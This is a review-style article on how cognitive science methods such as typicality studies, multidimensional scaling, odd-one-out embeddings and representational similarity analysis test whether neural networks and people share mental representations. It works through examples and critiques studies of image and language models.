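# Using cognitive models to test whether neural networks and people share mental representations

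## What is compared when a network is compared with a mind

Cognitive science is the study of how minds take in, store and use information. Many of its theories concern mental representations, which are internal states that stand for something, such as a kind of animal or a quantity, and that inform a person's judgments and choices. An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, whose connections change during training until the program produces the desired output. The best-known networks today are large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text and are used in chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their answers to psychologists' questions often resemble people's answers. Researchers have therefore begun to apply formal theories from cognitive science to networks to find out whether their internal representations also resemble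 people's.

A standard example is typicality. When psychologists ask people how good an example of a bird various animals are, people rate robins highly and penguins poorly, although they know that both are birds. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, call this typicality effect a fundamental behavioural signature of human concepts. A behavioural signature is a reliable pattern in human responses that some theories predict and others do not. The theory that a concept is simply a definition, for instance, does not predict typicality, because every animal that met the definition of a bird would be an equally good example of one.

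Researchers cannot directly observe the mental state that leads a rater to judge the robin a better example of a bird. The rater might compare each animal with an average bird, or with all the birds she remembers, or she might go by how often she has heard each animal called a bird. Any of these would put the robin first. Psychologists therefore collect further measurements for which these explanations make different predictions, such as response times, errors and similarity judgments. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe a classic case in which people are quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly. To explain the delay, psychologists proposed that memory links singing directly to canaries but flying to birds in general, so the question about flying takes an extra step. These links are a hypothesis that accounts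 for the response times, and no experimenter observed them.

A network representation is the pattern of activation that an input produces at a given place in the network. The word "robin", for example, produces a few thousand numbers at some layer. A researcher can read all of these numbers, but reading them does not show what effect they have on the rest of the network. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, make the same point about brains. If a statistical decoder can recover from brain activity which of two pictures a person saw, that activity contains the information. Saying that the brain region represents the picture also implies that other regions use the information, which needs separate evidence. "Representation" therefore means less when applied to a network, because the term does not require the pattern to guide judgment, as a mental representation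 does by definition.

### What a cognitive model adds

A table of ratings shows only that the robin scored higher than the penguin, whereas a cognitive model is a possible explanation of why, stated precisely enough to be proved wrong. It specifies a representation, a process that operates on it, and a rule that turns the result into responses.

In a model of typicality, the representation might place each bird at a point in a space with dimensions for size, ability to fly and song. The process might take the distance d from each bird's point to the average of all the points and convert it into a similarity, s = exp(−c·d), which falls from 1 towards 0 as d grows, more steeply when c is larger. The response rule might then give a rating of a + b·s, where a and b allow for how a particular person uses the rating scale. Once the modeller has estimated a, b and c from some of the ratings, she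 can use the model to predict the rating of any other bird whose size, flight and song she can look up.

One part of a cognitive model can be changed while the others stay the same. A prototype model predicts how typical a bird seems by comparing it with the average bird. An exemplar model can represent birds as the same points and use the same response rule, but sum the bird's similarities to every bird the person remembers. The two models can disagree about a duck, which lies far from the average bird but close to the remembered geese and swans, so people's typicality ratings can be evidence against one of them. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, take the representation from an image-processing network, combine it with a prototype model, an exemplar model or a third account of category structure, and compare each combination's predictions with human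 typicality ratings.

Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, say that cognitive models of this kind usually have fewer than 20 parameters, while the deep networks of the time had thousands to a billion. With so few parameters, a reader can see what the hypothesis is, but the modeller has to choose the dimensions by hand and may choose badly. A network learns its own dimensions, but Ma and Peters acknowledge the complaint that explaining a mind by a network replaces one black box with another. One remedy they describe is to fit the same cognitive model to the responses of people and of the network and compare the parameter estimates.

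### Marr's levels and the case for borrowing from psychology

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that researchers can study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those procedures. For typicality, the problem might be to guess an animal's properties knowing only that it is a bird. The points in a space and the comparison with their average belong to the algorithmic level, and neurons, or a network's units and weights, to the implementation level. Brains and networks differ in their physical parts, so if they share a representation, they share it at the algorithmic level.

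Ku and colleagues use Marr's scheme to argue that the methods of cognitive science can carry over to language models. They observe that computer scientists now study a capable system that they do not understand, as psychologists always have. When a company keeps its model's weights private, they can study only the model's behaviour. Psychologists spent some seventy years developing methods for this situation.

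Their examples cover all three levels. At the computational level, the analyst can start from the training objective. A system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. GPT-4, released in 2023, fit this prediction in a letter-counting test, where it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. At the algorithmic level, links that had not appeared under direct questioning appeared in a word-association task. GPT-4 tended to pair "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with management and salary, yet gave cautious answers when asked directly about women as managers. At the implementation level, they draw on neuroscience and warn that finding a pattern in the activations does not show that it contributes to the behaviour. To test that, a researcher has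 to alter the activations and observe what changes.

This is a persuasive case for trying the methods, but it is less certain that the results mean the same thing in a network. Ma and Peters point out that processing in deep networks lacks a sensible notion of time, because the hardware differs, so the canary experiment has no direct equivalent. The training objective is also not always as clear a starting point as Ku and colleagues suggest. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, note that commercial models go through several further rounds of tuning that outsiders know little about. They also doubt that studying a network's low-level mechanisms will explain why it departs from human thinking. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?*, a review article, gives a more hopeful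 account, arguing from recent work that researchers can interpret the internal mechanisms of networks in the functional terms that psychologists use.

### Three claims of rising strength

The statement that a network is like a person can mean any of the following.

The *response claim* is that the network gives the same responses as people. It rates the robin above the penguin, as people do, and matches their ratings of the other birds.

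The *geometry claim* is that the network's representations have the same pattern of distances among the items as people's do. For example, the robin is close to the sparrow and far from the penguin in both.

The *process claim* is that the network runs the same process as people over matching representations. For example, if people compare each bird with an average bird, the network does too.

Even a claim about responses alone must be tested separately in each domain. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, studied the typicality of events rather than animals. They asked 330 people and language models in 28 configurations how likely it is, for instance, that someone who thanks her boss means it, or is in tears. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on scored above 0.4 on both typical and atypical events (0.43 and 0.51), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect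 agreement. Ma and Peters note that a network can match human accuracy with a very different pattern of errors. Their strictest standard is that the whole distribution of responses to each stimulus should agree, so that p_human(r|s) ≈ p_network(r|s), where r is the response and s the stimulus. For some purposes, matching responses is enough. Shah and Varma hold that a model whose performance profile matches people's can be used to predict their behaviour, and they rank prediction above explanation.

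A network's geometry can match people's at the level of whole categories but not within them. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, grouped 1,049 items from classic typicality experiments by their representations in more than 40 language models. The groups overlapped well with the 34 human categories (about 0.55 at the best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is identity), so birds were mostly grouped with other birds. Agreement within categories was much weaker. In most models, the closeness of items such as "robin" and "penguin" to the word "bird" correlated below 0.2 with how typical people judged them to be. Representational similarity analysis is a fuller test, which correlates the two systems' complete tables of distances between items.

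Psychologists must infer the geometry of people's representations from their responses, but two studies suggest caution in doing the same with a network. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimates conceptual structure with three psychological techniques. The human estimates agreed with one another across techniques, languages and cultures. Estimates from a single language model agreed with one another less well, though each was fairly close to the human structure. A match on one task may therefore reveal little about the structure a model keeps across tasks. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) sets out a direct check, which compares the similarities implied by a model's word associations with the similarities among its internal activations. The paper treats the relation between them as an open question.

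A shared geometry also doesn't show that a network and a person use the same process. The prototype and exemplar models above use the same points in different ways. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decoders reveal aspects of the product of brain computation but not the process, and the same is true of a table of distances taken from a network. The network might even contain the human geometry but produce its ratings from something else, such as how often "robin" occurs near "bird".

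The claims are ordered by how much they assert about the inside of the system, but a claim that asserts more does not always imply one that asserts less. Two systems could have the same distances but use them differently, which would make the geometry claim true and the response claim false.

### Linking hypotheses

A person's rating and a network's activations are different kinds of thing, so comparing them requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects a quantity in the network to a human measure. For example, a researcher could compare people's ratings of how typical a robin is of birds with the cosine similarity between the network's activation patterns for "robin" and "bird", which is 1 when the two patterns point in the same direction. The researcher could instead use the probability that the network assigns to a sentence such as "a robin is a bird", or the answer it generates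 when given the rating question. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, conclude that a model can be called human-like only under a particular linking hypothesis.

The same language model can resemble people on one measure and not on another, even when the test items are the same. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) compared language models with the typicality ratings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975. It measured the probability each model gave to an item's category and how uncertain a population of models was about it. All the models gave higher probabilities for more typical items in nearly every category, consistent with the human ratings. Masked models, which fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, were also more certain about typical items, as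 people are. Causal models, which predict each word from the words before it and underlie most current chat systems, were less certain about them.

The choice of link can also change which kind of model performs better. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021), one test gave the models an invented fact about an item, such as that robins can dax, and measured how readily they extended it to the category. The scores' correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.45. Models that read from left to right did better than masked models of similar size on this test, but not on the study's other test, which used statements of category membership.

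Shani and colleagues interpret the weak correlations they found as evidence that the models organize concepts differently from people. But the correlations could also be weak because the comparison assumes that a model's representation of the word "bird" lies at the centre of its representations of individual birds, which may not be true. Shah and colleagues list the choice between the category's label and the average of its members among those that can materially alter the result.

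### What a score is worth

Human data are partly inconsistent, and no model can predict the inconsistency. This limits how well any model can score on a dataset, and the limit is called the noise ceiling. Suppose an experimenter splits her raters at random into two groups, and the groups' average ratings correlate at 0.81. A model that predicted the true averages perfectly would be expected to correlate with either group at 0.9, the square root of 0.81. A network that scores 0.45 reaches half of this ceiling. If the groups had correlated at only 0.25, the ceiling would be 0.5, and the same network would reach 90% of it. Chi and colleagues collected three ratings for each event, so some of the disagreement they report must come from inconsistency in the human ratings.

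A score can also be too high because the researcher has tuned something to the data. To guard against this, she can use held-out prediction, making all her choices on one part of the data and scoring the model on a separate part. Research on reading shows why this matters. Studies usually compare networks with readers using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to a word, on the hypothesis that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. On this measure, large language models had fitted human reading worse than small ones. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) instead took surprisal from the networks' intermediate layers, and the large models then did as well as the small ones or better. However, *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that the analysis picked the best layer for each dataset and measure and scored it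 on the same data. With dozens of layers to choose from, the best will look good partly by luck. The result may well be right, but it needs a test on new readers or new texts.

Held-out items are a weaker test when they resemble the items used for fitting. Ma and Peters warn that deep networks often generalize well within their training distribution but fail badly outside it, because they pick up correlations that people do not rely on. A model fitted to ratings of half the birds should therefore predict ratings of the other half and then, without any refitting, ratings of fruit and furniture.

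## Similarity judgments and the geometry of network representations

The geometry claim is about distances between representations. Psychologists were estimating these distances in people long before they had networks to compare them with, usually from similarity judgments. An experimenter asks people how alike two things are and takes a high rating to mean that their mental representations are close together. Ku and colleagues point out that the question is deliberately ambiguous. Because the experimenter does not say in what respect the things should be alike, raters have to rely on their own way of organizing them.

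### From ratings to a map

Suppose that people rate how different four things are, from 1 (nearly the same) to 10 (entirely different). The average is 1 for dog and cat, 2 for car and truck, 7 for cat and car, 8 for dog and car, 9 for dog and truck, and 10 for cat and truck. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which the psychologist Roger Shepard developed in the 1960s, turns such ratings into a map. A program gives each item a point and moves the points about until the distances between them follow the order of the ratings as closely as possible. Shepard's version uses only the order, since nobody knows whether a rating of 8 stands for twice the distance of a rating of 4. The usual measure of misfit is stress:

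stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

Here d is the distance between two points on the map, and the values d̂ are the numbers that come closest to these distances while keeping the pairs in the order of the ratings. A stress of 0 means the map reproduces that order perfectly.

The modeller has to decide how many dimensions the map needs. One is not enough in this example, because the cat is closer than the dog to the car, but the dog is closer than the cat to the truck. On a line with the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other, one of the animals would be closer to both vehicles. A flat map can fit these distances by using one dimension to separate animals from vehicles and a second to separate the dog and the truck from the cat and the car. The second dimension might be size. That interpretation comes from the modeller, because rotating the whole map leaves every distance unchanged and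 so its axes have no meaning of their own.

Hierarchical clustering turns the same ratings into a tree. It first joins the two closest items, dog and cat, then car and truck, and finally the two pairs, which differ from each other by 8.5 on average. A tree suits items that people sort into kinds and subkinds, while a map is better for items that vary continuously, such as colours. When people rate the similarity of colours, MDS produces the colour wheel, with violet next to red even though their wavelengths lie at opposite ends of the visible range. However, MDS assumes that similarity behaves like distance, which the psychologist Amos Tversky disputed.

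### Odd-one-out choices

Rating every pair soon becomes impractical. THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs, contains 1.7 million pairs, so researchers who use it ask people to pick the odd one out of three objects instead. *VICE* (2022), a paper on a method for analysing such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The participant decides which two are most alike, and the remaining object is the odd one out. Participants don't have to use a rating scale, and the third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes the main dataset, for which Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people online. These choices cover fewer than one in 200 of the roughly one billion possible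 triplets.

Hebart and colleagues turned the choices into a representation with a method called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object i a list of numbers xᵢ, one for each dimension and none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their values, xᵢ·xⱼ, and the probability that a person judges i and j to be the most alike of the three objects i, j and k is

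P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose there are only two dimensions, artificial and animal-related, and the suit has the values (1, 0), the car (2, 0) and the flamingo (0, 2). The suit and the car then have a similarity of 2, and the other pairs have a similarity of 0. The formula predicts that people will pick the flamingo as the odd one out e²/(e² + 2) = 79% of the time. A program searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable, with a penalty that pushes most values to zero.

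The values are mostly zero and never negative, and rotating the space would break these properties. The axes are therefore fixed, unlike those of an MDS map, and people can usually name them. The THINGS choices yielded 66 dimensions. The labels in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "food-related" and "animal-related", which describe what an object is, and "red" and "tubular", which describe how it looks.

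Researchers can test a space fitted to similarity judgments by using it to predict judgments left out of the fitting. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. A three-dimensional space fitted to 90% of their 3,600 choices predicted the rest with 75% accuracy. People agreed with one another to the same extent, which left little room for a better space to improve the predictions.

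### Comparing two geometries

A network layer may have thousands of units, and no unit corresponds to a particular dimension of human judgment. Representational similarity analysis avoids the need to match units to dimensions by comparing only the dissimilarities between items. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) defines the dissimilarity of two images as one minus the correlation between the activation patterns they produce in a network. Suppose a network gives the dissimilarities below for the four items, shown alongside the earlier human ratings.

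| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Human rank | Network distance | Network rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| dog–car | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 9 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| cat–car | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| cat–truck | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| car–truck | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher ranks the pairs within each system and correlates the ranks. For n pairs whose squared rank differences sum to D, the rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)). Here n is 6 and D is 8, so the result is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. The calculation fits no parameters to the human data.

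A network could get most of the 0.77 score just by distinguishing animals from vehicles. If it ranked the two within-kind pairs (dog–cat and car–truck) as closer than the other four, and otherwise ordered the pairs at random, it would score 0.69 on average. The distances for the network in the table fit exactly on a line, with the cat at 0, the dog at 2, the car at 9 and the truck at 10, whereas the human ratings needed a second dimension. Because RSA measures overall agreement, one missing dimension may lower the score only a little. Confounds can also raise the score, for example if the photographs of animals all have green backgrounds.

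### Image networks before and after reweighting

*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) is the founding study of this kind for image networks. It used 120 photographs in each of six domains: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set called "various". More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within a domain from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 pairs in a domain received ten ratings.

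They then ran the photographs through four networks that had learned to sort 1.2 million other photographs into 1,000 categories. At the last hidden layer of VGG, the network that matched people best, each photograph becomes a list of 4,096 activations, or features. Peterson and colleagues put these into a matrix F, with a row for each photograph and a column for each feature, and predicted the whole table of similarities as

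S = FFᵀ.

The predicted similarity of photographs i and j is sᵢⱼ = Σₖ fᵢₖfⱼₖ, which is large when both photographs have high values, or both have low values, on the same features. This linking hypothesis gives every feature equal weight. It accounted for 58% of the variance in ratings of animals but only 19% in ratings of furniture.

When analyzed with multidimensional scaling and clustering, the human ratings of animals produced separate clusters and a sensible family tree, but the network's similarities produced neither. An unsupervised network, trained to generate images without category labels, matched human judgments less well than hand-designed image features that predate deep learning. In AlexNet, the only network that Peterson and colleagues examined layer by layer, agreement with human judgments rose with depth up to the last hidden layer and then fell at the output.

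Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, found a similar gap with a different task. Sixteen people arranged 92 pictures of objects on a screen, placing similar ones close together. The researchers compared two image networks with simple models built from other people's labels for the pictures, some naming visible features, such as "eye", and others naming categories, such as "animal". The last layer of each network predicted the arrangements better than nearly all the visible-feature models, but the category labels predicted them better than any layer. All but one participant reported grouping the pictures by category.

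Peterson and colleagues next allowed the features to count unequally:

S = FWFᵀ, or sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖfᵢₖfⱼₖ.

W is a matrix with one weight per feature on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ridge regression sets the weights by minimizing the squared error of the predicted ratings plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because there are 4,096 weights and only 7,140 average ratings to fit. The table gives the proportion of variance explained (R²) for VGG. "New pairs" were not used to fit the weights, although each photograph in them might have appeared in other pairs that were. "New images" are photographs that were not used in the fitting at all.

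| Domain | Reliability of human ratings | Unweighted | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Various | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The reweighted features predicted similarity ratings for new pairs nearly as well as the reliability of the ratings allowed, and they recovered almost all of the clusters and the family tree of the animals.

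### Does reweighting reveal a shared representation or build one?

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three tasks: measuring how closely two systems' representations agree, bringing them into a common space, and changing one system to increase the agreement. The unweighted comparison is a measurement. Reweighting uses the human ratings to adjust the network's representations for the comparison, so a high score afterwards no longer describes the network as its developers trained it.

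Peterson and colleagues have good reasons to think that the weights bring out structure already present in the network's features. A weight can strengthen, weaken or reverse a feature's contribution, but it cannot add a feature that the network never computed. When they shuffled the features and repeated the fitting, the variance explained never reached 0.01. To test the weights on a different behaviour, they divided 120 new photographs in each domain into groups by predicted similarity and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People learned groups based on the reweighted similarities more easily than groups based on the unweighted ones. With older, hand-designed features, reweighting made the groups harder to learn.

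The table shows that reweighting helped less on new images than on new pairs. For furniture, it raised the score from 0.19 to 0.67 on new pairs but only to 0.35 on new images. Across the six domains, the improvement on new images was between a quarter and three-fifths of the improvement on new pairs. Much of the rest must have come from the weights fitting particular photographs.

The weights also failed to transfer from one domain to another. Those fitted to animals explained 2% of the variance for furniture, and in all thirty transfers the reweighted features did worse than the unweighted ones. Peterson and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because each domain contains information about only a few of the features. They compare the weights to attention, since people may also attend to different features when they judge fruit than when they judge cars. That is plausible, but it makes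 the weights part of the explanation, and nothing in the network determines which set to use for a new domain.

Fitting weights to all six domains together doubled the variance explained, from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to any five domains predicted the sixth about as well, which would be the best evidence for a general human-like geometry inside the network. But these held-out scores are hard to reconcile with the other results, because the score for fruits is 0.63 when fruits were left out of the fitting and only 0.53 when the weights were fitted to fruits.

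The study shows that the network's features contain much of the information that people's similarity judgments depend on. The network itself may use that information differently, because its later layers have their own weights for the same features. Similarly, the brain may not use information in the same way as a decoder applied to its activity.

### Geometry from a model's own judgments

Researchers can ask a language model for similarity ratings, as they would ask a person, instead of analysing its activations. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. Four of the modalities involve hearing (pitch, loudness, spoken consonants and instrument timbre), and the other two are colour and taste. The models received text descriptions of the stimuli, such as hex codes for colours,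 and three human ratings as examples. The researchers collected ten ratings of each pair from each model and correlated the averages with human data.

The best model's correlation was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. MDS produced the familiar colour wheel from GPT-4's colour ratings. People hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and GPT-3's ratings had the same peak at twelve semitones, so its MDS map of pitch was a helix with one turn per octave.

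These results show that text contains a lot of information about how things look and sound. They are weaker evidence on whether the models represent colour and pitch as people do. A model could calculate the similarity of two colours from their codes, which list the amounts of red, green and blue. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, its explanation included octaves and harmonic relations, so it may have applied music theory where people rely on hearing. The four older human datasets might also have been in the training text, although the pitch and consonant data were new.

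Marjieh and colleagues consider GPT-4 to be on a par with people for consonants, because its correlation of 0.57 exceeds the 0.46 between two halves of the human raters. But the noise ceiling is higher than 0.46, since a perfect model should reach at least √0.46, or about 0.68.

The THINGS task allows the same approach on a larger scale. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of the 1,854 objects by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, which also accepts images. They applied SPoSE to each group's judgments and obtained 66 dimensions each time. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret (for example, "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern"), and their spaces agreed strongly with the human one. Because SPoSE fixes its axes, this is a closer comparison than a correlation between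 two tables of distances. It still compares answers, since the 66 dimensions summarize what the models chose and need not exist in their activations.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses internal representations from LLaMA3-70B, a language model, to predict people's odd-one-out choices in the THINGS dataset. The representations of the model, which had learned from text, diverged on some visually grounded dimensions from the judgments of people, who had seen photographs.

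Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, looked for individual dimensions of human perception in models that take both images and text. They asked the models to rate all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs of rocks from 1 to 9. They made an MDS map from each model's ratings, with eight dimensions to match an existing map from human ratings. The axes of an MDS map are arbitrary, so they aligned the maps using Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales one map to fit another as closely as possible. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.73 for texture, but only 0.32 for hue (red against green).

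The low correlation for hue depended on the number of dimensions in GPT-4o's map. When Sanders and colleagues gave the map ten dimensions instead of eight and aligned it with the human map, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. With 360 rocks, adding two dimensions could not have raised it that much by chance. GPT-4o's ratings reflected hue, but too weakly for it to appear in the eight-dimensional map. People and the model therefore seem to share the dimension but weight it differently, a difference that a single correlation between two tables of ratings would not show.

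ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier, did much worse, with an average correlation of 0.54 across the eight dimensions, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. But the two figures depend on different linking hypotheses. GPT-4o saw both rocks and compared them, whereas ResNet-50 processed each rock separately and the researchers measured the distance between the two activation patterns. Sanders and colleagues suggest that part of GPT-4o's advantage comes from comparing the rocks.

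GPT-4o's map also predicted how people sort the rocks into geological categories, and it did so better than the map from human ratings. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human ratings, since most pairs had received only one or two.

### Which design choices predict alignment

Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 openly available language models to find out what makes a model's geometry more human-like. They took 128 objects from THINGS and asked each model 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used the answers to build a 30-dimensional space for each model. They scored each model by the proportion of variance in the human space that the model's space explains after Procrustes analysis.

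Larger models scored higher, as did models with more training data, but larger models also tend to be trained on more data. When Studdiford and colleagues entered all the properties into one regression, the strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. The width of the network's layers and the length of text it could process also predicted scores. The number of parameters no longer did, and training on images predicted slightly lower scores, though few models had such training. The main findings also held for a set of 213 emotion words.

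The result for instruction tuning has two possible explanations. The tuning may reorganize what a model represents, as Studdiford and colleagues suggest, or it may make the model better at answering the question. The model has to reply with the name of one item and nothing else, and a model without instruction tuning may sometimes answer unreliably. Unreliable answers would make the estimate of its geometry less accurate, even if its internal representations were as human-like as those of the tuned version. Studdiford and colleagues used answers because there is no agreed way to decide which activations to compare across models. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same model's activations before and after tuning.

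Models that did well on general benchmarks usually had more human-like geometries. Alignment scores had a correlation of 0.74 with scores on BigBenchHard, a demanding reasoning benchmark. But GPT-5.4, which scores 90.9 on BigBenchHard, had a lower alignment score than some open models with far lower benchmark results. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, had a notably high alignment score despite being tiny by comparison.

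Mehta and Bonner reached an even less expected result with image networks. These networks are usually trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Mehta and Bonner trained networks from scratch on the same photographs but with 2 to 64 broad classes. To define the classes, they took an existing network's representations of the photographs, found the directions along which these varied most, and split the photographs at the median of each, so that three splits gave eight classes.

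Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched human similarity judgments in THINGS better than networks trained on all 1,000 categories. The best of them also beat every existing network in the comparison, including large ones trained on far more images. Mehta and Bonner chose the layer to compare using 370 of the objects and calculated the score on the other 1,484, so the advantage does not come from choosing a layer that happened to fit the scored objects. The advantage appeared in four kinds of network architecture, even when the networks with fewer classes were trained on only about 1% of the photographs. Eight classes defined by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoors or outdoors) produced the advantage, but classes based on raw pixel values did not.

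This may mean that people's visual representations also grow out of a few broad distinctions, or that the THINGS score mostly measures such distinctions. The 1,854 objects range from animals to tools, so the great majority of pairs cross a category boundary, and a network that separates the categories cleanly will rank most pairs correctly. The same was true of the four-item example and of the pictures that Jozwik and colleagues used, for which category labels matched people's judgments better than any network layer did.

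Mehta and Bonner report that the coarse network did better in all ten broad categories they examined and for 82% of individual objects. But a gorilla's score, for example, is based on its distances to all the other objects, most of which are not animals. A test of the finer structure would use only the distances between animals. Mehta and Bonner accept that people must need further learning to tell similar things apart.

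Other researchers train networks directly on human similarity judgments. Sucholutsky and colleagues illustrate a transformation that corrects the arrangement of large groups, such as animals, plants, food and drinks, but leaves neighbouring items as they were. This training may make a network more useful, but the network's agreement with the judgments it learned from is no longer evidence that networks and people arrive at the same geometry independently. Mehta and Bonner's networks never learned from similarity judgments, so their agreement with people is more informative.

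### When ratings agree more than geometry does

In the studies so far, when people treat two items as similar, the network tends to as well. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) found weaker agreement for language that people do not mean literally. They wrote or collected 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcastic remarks and Gen Z slang such as "This food is gas". Several language models rated every sentence, and 211 students rated about 32 sentences each. Rating a sentence meant answering 40 questions about it on a ten-point scale, such as how sarcastic or concerning it was.

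Bollepally and colleagues first correlated the models' ratings with people's. Then they treated the 40 ratings of each sentence as its position in a space, calculated the distances between sentences, and used RSA to compare the models' distances with people's. Most models matched people better on ratings than on distances. With the second of two prompts, GPT-4 scored 0.76 for ratings and 0.64 for distances, and Mistral-7B scored 0.69 and 0.49. Idioms and slang were among the weaker categories. They conclude that similar answers may come from different representations.

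That conclusion goes beyond the data, because both measures use the same answers and neither uses a model's internal states. Averaging also explains part of the gap. The first measure uses average ratings for a whole category of sentences, so errors on single sentences largely cancel out, while the second uses sentences one at a time. Noise probably does not explain the whole gap, since two random halves of the students agreed on the geometry at 0.75 or better.

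The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did not fit the pattern. With the first prompt, it scored 0.31 for ratings and 0.49 for geometry. The second prompt differed only in asking for a number from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence reason. With that prompt, the ratings score barely changed, at 0.30, but the geometry score fell to 0.19.

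## Experiments designed to break an apparent match

A network can match people's similarity judgments without using the features that people use, because many features occur together. Balloons and light bulbs, for example, are both round and glossy, and dogs are neither. A system that represented only shape and a system that represented only gloss would both place the bulb near the balloon and far from the dog. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. Testing with more photographs of ordinary objects would not expose it if roundness and gloss occurred together in them too. Researchers have therefore made artificial stimuli that separate such features, and have calculated similarity scores for networks whose features they already know.

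### What a single pixel does to a similarity score

Dujmović and colleagues began with two formulas for the similarity of two points on a plane. One depends on the straight-line distance between the points, the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. They drew two clouds of 50 points, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 apart, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.25, so points in different clouds are dissimilar under both formulas, and the two tables of pairwise similarities correlate strongly. Then they moved the centres to (1, 1) and (8, 8) and spread the points more widely. The centres are still 9.9 apart, but they now lie in the same direction from the origin, so the cosine is 1 and the angle no longer separates the clouds. The correlation between the tables was low, although neither formula had changed. They call this dependence on the stimuli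 a modulation effect.

They then produced both effects in image networks. They trained a copy of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. Next they added one pixel to every photograph, in a position that indicated the category. A search program chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.9 with the normal network's distances between categories. Another copy of VGG-16, trained on the altered photographs, learned to rely on the pixel. It classified the altered photographs perfectly but the originals at close to chance. On the altered photographs, its RSA score with the normal network was still about as high as the score between two normal networks.

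When the pixels were moved so that the distances between their positions were unrelated or opposed to the normal network's distances, the networks trained on them still classified the altered photographs perfectly, but their RSA scores were much lower. Every pixel-trained network had a low RSA score when the test photographs had no added pixel.

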